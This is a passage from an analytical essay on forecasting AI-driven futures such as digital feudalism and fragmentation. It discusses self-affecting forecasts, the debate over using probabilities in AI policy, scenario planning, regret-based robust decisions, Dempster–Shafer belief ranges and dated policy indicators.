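Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a public forecast can change events and still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the argument. Let *q* be the published probability and *R*(*q*) the chance of the event once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if *q* = *R*(*q*). Since *R*(*q*) lies between 0 and 1, it is at least *q* when *q* = 0 and at most *q* when *q* = 1. If *R* has no sudden jumps, the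 two must be equal for some *q*.

For example, suppose feudalism has an 80% chance if nobody expects it, and that every 10 points of published probability frightens people into lowering the chance by 5 points:

$$R(q) = 0.8 - 0.5q$$

Publishing a forecast of 90% lowers the chance to 35%. Publishing 80%, which would have been right if kept secret, lowers it to 40%. The only forecast that is still right once published is 0.8/1.5, or about 53%.

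A forecaster who could keep publishing might find that figure by trial and error. After seeing 90% produce 35%, they could publish 35%, which would produce 62.5%, then publish 62.5%, which would produce 49%, and so on towards 53%. A central bank that forecasts inflation every few months can do something like this, but someone forecasting an end state has to get the figure right without practice.

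Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses how much the forecaster has to know, including how much people will believe the forecast. If readers in the example respond only half as strongly, the self-consistent figure rises from 53% to 64%, so forecasters who don't know how strongly readers will respond may be unable to find the correct forecast even when one exists.

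There may also be no correct forecast. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites a critic who doubts that people's reactions are as smooth as the proof requires. For example, a government might act only if experts put the chance of feudalism at 60% or more, and its action might cut that chance from 80% to 30%. Any published figure below 60% would then be too low, and any figure of 60% or more would be too high. Jordan (1980) also showed, in *On the predictability of economic events*, that even in well-behaved model economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still maintained, in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct alternative. For end states, the more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how society would react.

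Forecasts can also help cause the outcomes they predict. Gordon Moore said that his forecast of steady progress in computer chips, known as Moore's Law, became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies feared falling behind it. A forecast of the great fragmentation could have the same effect if governments start racing because they expect others to race. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this effect by moving an outcome's probability towards the published forecast. If fragmentation would otherwise have a 30% chance and the published forecast had a weight of 80%, publishing 90% would raise the chance to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%.

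That forecaster would look fairly well calibrated, even though the chance was only 30% before they published anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means predicting the world as it is, from steering, which means pushing the world towards something easier to predict. Both can earn a good score, so you can't tell from a forecaster's record alone which one they did.

### Warnings meant to come out false

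Mostaque wants people to act on his odds and prevent the futures he thinks most likely. For a 90% forecast of feudalism, he would get an excellent Brier score if everyone ignored him and feudalism came, and a bad one if readers built enough of his Symbiotic Zones to stop it. But a critic can't assume that a failed forecast was a successful warning, because anyone who wrongly predicts disaster could claim the same.

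Forecasters also face a choice between accuracy and persuasion. In the example where 53% is the self-consistent forecast, publishing it leaves a 53% chance of feudalism, while publishing 100% lowers the chance to 30%. Someone who cares more about preventing feudalism than about being right has a reason to exaggerate. But exaggerating can backfire. If it makes readers respond half as strongly, publishing 100% leaves a 55% chance, slightly worse than the 53% from the honest forecast.

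One book probably has a much smaller effect than in this example, and if hardly anyone reacts to it, the published odds can be close to the private ones. Reflexivity matters more for forecasts that governments or large companies use in their plans.

To warn people and still make forecasts that can be checked, a writer can publish separate probabilities, such as 80% if nobody acts and 30% if people do, and specify in advance what counts as acting. Only the probability whose condition is met can be tested. If the zones spread and feudalism came anyway, that would be evidence against the 30%, but the 80% would remain untested.

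## Making decisions without a single probability

Long before anyone can test a forecast of society's end state, governments have to decide how to tax AI companies, which chips to export and whether to allow open models. They could collect the best available odds and act on them. Some critics would rather leave odds out of such decisions, though most of their arguments are about human extinction rather than feudalism or fragmentation.

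### The dispute over odds in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) considers three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An inductive estimate relies on similar past events, as a car insurer's does, but there are no past cases of AI driving a species like ours extinct. A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model. Physicists can work out the risk from large asteroids because they have data on thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and government. The remaining option is a subjective estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess.

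At the end of the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research. But they think a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability with no method behind it isn't a justification. They also doubt that officials interpret the numbers well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's estimate would be about a thousand times lower.

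Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who refuse to give numbers are still making judgements about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean.

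Spending decisions contain the same kind of hidden judgement. Suppose a government pays £1 billion for a measure that would halve the chance of a £100 billion loss. If it cares only about average costs, the measure is worth buying only if the chance of the loss is at least 2%. Buying it therefore implies a judgement that the chance is at least that high, even if no official wrote the number down.

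Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to find. In one of Hickman's own examples, someone puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's total. Hickman doesn't mention this, and readers couldn't have found it if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead of giving numbers.

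Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published earlier in 2024 on Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with his position in principle. Alexander points out that "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which is far harder, while percentages can express the difference. Some object that a percentage implies more knowledge than the forecaster has. He replies that 50% is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a coin that you know is biased but not which way. The percentage describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

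A government needs to ask how much evidence supports a probability, because the answer affects whether it should act now or wait. Suppose you can bet on one toss of a coin. If the coin is fair, examining it first won't help you. If it has either two heads or two tails, and both are equally likely, the chance of heads is still 50%, but looking at the coin first guarantees that you win.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Research might similarly show whether machines can replace nearly all workers, but it probably can't show in advance how voters will respond.

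### Which arguments apply to feudalism and fragmentation

The objection to inductive estimates is weaker here than for extinction, because states have broken up and small elites have taken power many times. Choosing which cases to count is still a problem, though, and none of them involved machines that could replace human labour.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks, but this hardly applies to Mostaque, who thinks feudalism or fragmentation is very likely. They imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the difference with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. For probabilities as large as Mostaque's, a few hundred forecasts can reveal a five-point error.

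The argument about justification applies fully if a government wants to ban open models or nationalise AI companies because of an estimate that feudalism is 85% likely. It applies less to cheap measures that restrict nobody, such as publishing figures on who runs AI computing. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI's economic and political effects as a guide to lower-stakes policies, so they might accept a forecast of the five largest companies' share of AI computing in 2030 while rejecting a probability for feudalism itself.

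Alexander's argument for clear language works just as well against a phrase like "the vast majority". He also relies on the success of forecasters such as the Samotsvety team. If Samotsvety gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who uses that figure will do better over time than one who picks a number at random, but no team has a similar record of forecasting end states.

Hickman values forecasts partly because people can watch them change. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. A yearly forecast of feudalism could show a change in informed opinion in the same way.

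A separate problem, raised by a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that choosing a policy requires estimating how much difference it would make. We can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody acts, but it is hard to say what "nobody acts" means for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

The overall odds of an outcome can matter less than how much a policy would change them. Suppose one official gives feudalism a 20% chance and another gives it 90%, but both think that a public fund owning shares in AI companies would lower the chance by 5 percentage points. If they agree on how bad feudalism would be, they should be willing to pay the same amount for the fund.

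### What happened when climate scientists left out the odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It gave them no probabilities and wrote that none of them was the most likely.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature*. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. He worried that if the experts who wrote the scenarios didn't provide odds, other people would invent their own. Two months later, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, which nobody can make of future societies. They also feared that expert guesses would make people forget how uncertain the future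 was.

People were already coming up with their own probabilities. In the month of that reply, two climate scientists who wanted a probability range for future warming published a calculation that treated 35 emissions scenarios as equally likely. The result of an even split depends on how the list was drawn up, as it does with AI futures. The IPCC had sorted its 40 scenarios into four families, one of which contained 17. An even split over all 40 would give that family more than a 40% chance, largely because modellers had written more versions of it.

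A later set of scenarios had a different problem. One of them, RCP8.5, described a future with very high emissions. Its designers meant it to explore the upper end of the range, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Nature* in 2020, noting that the scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century and that existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. Other scientists defended the scenario because it had closely matched total emissions up to that point.

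Leaving out the odds therefore didn't stop people from treating one scenario as the expected future. But publishing odds in 2011, when RCP8.5 came out, might not have helped much. Coal use had grown rapidly for a decade, and few people expected solar panel prices to fall by about 90% over the next decade, so experts might have given the scenario a fairly high probability.

Mostaque calls feudalism the "default", a label that could mislead readers in the same way as "business as usual". Either label can make a future seem likely without a probability that anyone could challenge.

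### Testing plans against scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, decided not to give odds for its AI scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings, that officials can use to test their plans.

In the "Big AI" scenario, a few American companies dominate the market by 2027. In one ending, "The agent economy", a European company builds a model that competes with theirs. One American company withdraws from the European Union, and people who dislike the remaining American products can switch. The other ending, "Silicon blackmail", is close to digital feudalism. Five companies control the tools that everyone uses at work, and Europe has no good alternative when they threaten to leave.

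Suppose a minister wants to run the country's tax offices on an American AI model. That plan would probably work in "The agent economy" but could fail in "Silicon blackmail". A contract that let the offices move to a model on their own computers would cost more but could work in both. The minister can find the first plan's weakness without any probabilities. But it's hard to decide how much more to pay for the safer contract without some idea of how likely "Silicon blackmail" is.

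Writing the scenarios also involved judgements about likelihood. CFG says it chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others. These have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

Some of those choices are debatable. CFG ruled out an escalating arms race between the United States and China unless AI could already automate much of AI research, because it thought governments would otherwise not care enough. That excludes the possibility that governments race, and society fragments, because they fear a breakthrough that hasn't happened. CFG also assumed that, without a treaty, no developer could be a year ahead of everyone else while the leading American company was less than a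 year ahead of China's. Under CFG's definitions, these can both be true if the leading developer is Chinese.

Counting the ten endings wouldn't give useful odds either. CFG left out worlds in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse because it thought the ones with misuse mattered more for policy, not because it considered the others unlikely. Someone who treated the endings as a sample of possible futures would therefore be too pessimistic about open models.

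### Policies that do acceptably in many futures

In robust decision making, a method researchers at RAND developed, analysts compare policies by testing each one in many possible futures, often with a computer model, and looking for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy and test it again. They aim to find a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

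One way to measure this is regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same future. If *V*(*a*, *s*) is the value of policy *a* in future *s*, then

$$\text{regret}(a, s) = \max_b V(b, s) - V(a, s)$$

The table below gives four policies invented scores from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent). The columns are pressures society might face rather than end states, because the policy helps determine which end state follows.

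| Policy | Pressure towards feudalism | Pressure towards fragmentation | AI is hard to control | AI progress stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License a few companies to build powerful AI | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Promote open models and competition | 8 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Create a public fund and strengthen defences | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Wait | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Licensing does badly under pressure towards feudalism because it protects the companies that already lead. Open models do badly if AI is hard to control, because nobody can recall them. The public fund with stronger defences is never the best policy, but its largest regret is only 3, so a cautious government might choose it without estimating how likely each column is.

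The table can also show which odds matter. If the other three columns are equally likely, open models have the best average score when the chance that AI is hard to control is below 25%, the public fund when it is between 25% and 40%, and licensing when it is above 40%. Officials who disagree about that chance may still agree on the policy. If they don't, they know which probability to discuss.

But this method can't correct for a future missing from the list. If we delete the column in which AI is hard to control, promoting open models has a largest regret of only 1 and becomes the most robust policy. The scores can also be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor object to cost-benefit analysis of AI partly because nobody knows how large the effects of many policies would be, or even whether they would help or harm. This makes the scores as hard to defend as the odds.

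They do use robustness as a principle, though, and prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong. They see much the same conflict as in the table. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market, while open models would make the market less concentrated but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. Their "no regret" policies include protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and support for a free press. They also favour promoting open models cautiously, as long as governments are ready to change course.

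A policy can look robust and still be hard to carry out. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to dangerous capabilities gains a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather protect hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. But they concede that this requires many agencies to work together, which the American federal government does poorly, whereas a president can impose some restrictions alone.

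Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against estimates of P(doom), lists other ways institutions act without a probability. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and wait for an agreed milestone before spending more. *Radical Optionality* argues for keeping options open because, within ten years, AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and nobody yet knows the best response. But if feudalism would be very hard to undo, a government that waits for more evidence may lose the option of preventing it.

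### A range instead of a single number

Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that forecasters report how much of a forecast reflects ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two sides don't have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assumed that the hidden sides had the same proportion of stars as the visible ones, you would give a probability of 1/3. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it.

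The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an analyst assign a weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. If *m*(*B*) is the weight on a group *B*, then for any outcome or group of outcomes *A*,

$$\text{Belief}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Plausibility}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B)$$

Belief is the sum of the weights that can only support *A*, and Plausibility is the sum of all the weights that could support it. Lohn uses only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, but the same sums work for more than two.

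Suppose an analyst puts a weight of 0.2 on feudalism, 0.1 on fragmentation and 0.05 on symbiosis. The analyst puts another 0.25 on "feudalism or fragmentation" because some evidence, such as the weakening of democratic institutions, favours one of the two without showing which. The remaining 0.4 is left open. The possible outcomes don't overlap, and they include "anything else".

| Outcome | Belief | Plausibility |
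|---|---|---|
| Feudalism | 20% | 85% |
| Fragmentation | 10% | 75% |
| Feudalism or fragmentation | 55% | 95% |
| Symbiosis | 5% | 45% |
| Anything else | 0% | 40% |

If a policy makes sense whenever the probability of feudalism or fragmentation is at least 50%, the range of 55% to 95% is enough to justify it. If the policy makes sense only above 70%, the range doesn't show whether it is justified, and the government would need more evidence or a more robust policy.

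This method also makes the result depend less on how many futures are listed. If the analyst split the open 0.4 evenly over feudalism, fragmentation and symbiosis, the chance of feudalism or fragmentation would be 82%. If the analyst split it evenly over six futures, the chance would be 68%. The range is 55% to 95% with either list, because the analyst doesn't have to divide the open weight.

Lohn also uses the method to find out what people disagree about. In one study, sceptics gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.1%, and concerned experts gave it 25%. Lohn converts certainty of catastrophe (*C*) and certainty of no catastrophe (*N*) into a probability with the formula *C*/(*C* + *N*). Both groups could have a Belief in catastrophe (*C*) of 0.05%, with the sceptics about 50% certain that it won't happen (*N*) and the concerned experts 0.15% certain. They would then agree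 about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn can't tell whether the groups meant this, because nobody asked them.

Combining several people's answers is harder. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. The usual method, Dempster's rule, gives a combined Belief of 32% if both experts leave the remaining probability unassigned, but about 4% if they assign it to there being no catastrophe. Both results assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is unlikely if they have read the same papers.

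Dempster's rule can produce absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1979 with a medical example. In a version adapted to AI futures, one expert puts 0.99 on feudalism and 0.01 on symbiosis, while another puts 0.99 on fragmentation and 0.01 on symbiosis. Dempster's rule gives symbiosis 100% because it is the only outcome that both allow, though each expert considered it very unlikely. Yager's rule, an alternative that Lohn also describes, treats the conflict as ignorance. It gives symbiosis a Belief of 0.01% and leaves the other 99.99% open.

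Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes, and warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability. He also accepts that the weights, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. A very cautious analyst can always give a range from 0% to 100%, which can't be wrong but is useless. His practical advice is modest and easier to accept. Officials should keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Alexander presumably wouldn't object, since he invites people to ask how much evidence is behind his numbers.

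### Indicators with dates

If a government plans to wait for evidence, it should decide in advance what evidence would change its policy. CFG's questions are a useful model because many have checkable thresholds. For example, its test for mass job losses is whether AI raises American unemployment by at least 5 percentage points. The table below gives a few indicators for Mostaque's futures, with illustrative thresholds and responses.

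| Indicator | Threshold and date | Points towards | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the top AI developer | At least a year ahead of every rival on 31 December 2028 | Feudalism | Give competitors access to its data and computing |
| Labour's share of American GDP | Below 50% for two years in a row by the end of 2032 | Feudalism | Pay citizens a dividend from a public fund |
| Blocked websites | Two large blocs each block over a quarter of the other's 100 most visited sites on 31 December 2028 | Fragmentation | Protect shared technical standards and the channel for AI incidents |
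| Portable AI agents | A quarter of adults in a large country can move their agent to another supplier by the end of 2030 | Symbiosis | Require other suppliers to allow the same |

The same indicator can be evidence for one future and against another. A developer's large lead makes feudalism more likely, but it could make loss of control less likely. CFG notes that a developer with a year's lead would have more time to make its AI safe, and that governments would find it easier to intervene. The graders of *AI 2027* put the leading company no more than two months ahead, so by this measure neither effect is happening yet.

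The threshold also has to leave time to act. Since the Google search case took almost five years, a response that depends on the courts would need an early warning. Earlier thresholds cause more false alarms, but these matter less if the planned response takes few resources and can be reversed.

Mostaque's statement that there will be many internets by 2028 could serve as an indicator, but whether it comes true depends on what counts as a separate internet. If it is enough for a government to block much of the outside world, the statement was arguably true before he published it. China had its Great Firewall, North Korea gave most users only a domestic network, and Russia had blocked Facebook and Instagram. If a separate internet must have its own system of addresses and be unable to connect to the rest, the statement is still false, because computers in the United States and China share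 one system. It is also still false if rival blocs must block each other's sites, because the blocking is mostly one-way. The deadline also needs to be specified, because "by 2028" could mean the first day of that year or the last.

Blocking in both directions, as in the table, would make a better indicator. Suppose you give fragmentation a 30% chance, and you think such blocking has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2028 if the world is heading for fragmentation and a 15% chance if it isn't. Your probability of fragmentation should rise to 63% if the blocking appears by then and fall to 17% if it doesn't. China's existing firewall shouldn't change your 30%, because you already knew about it when you chose that figure.
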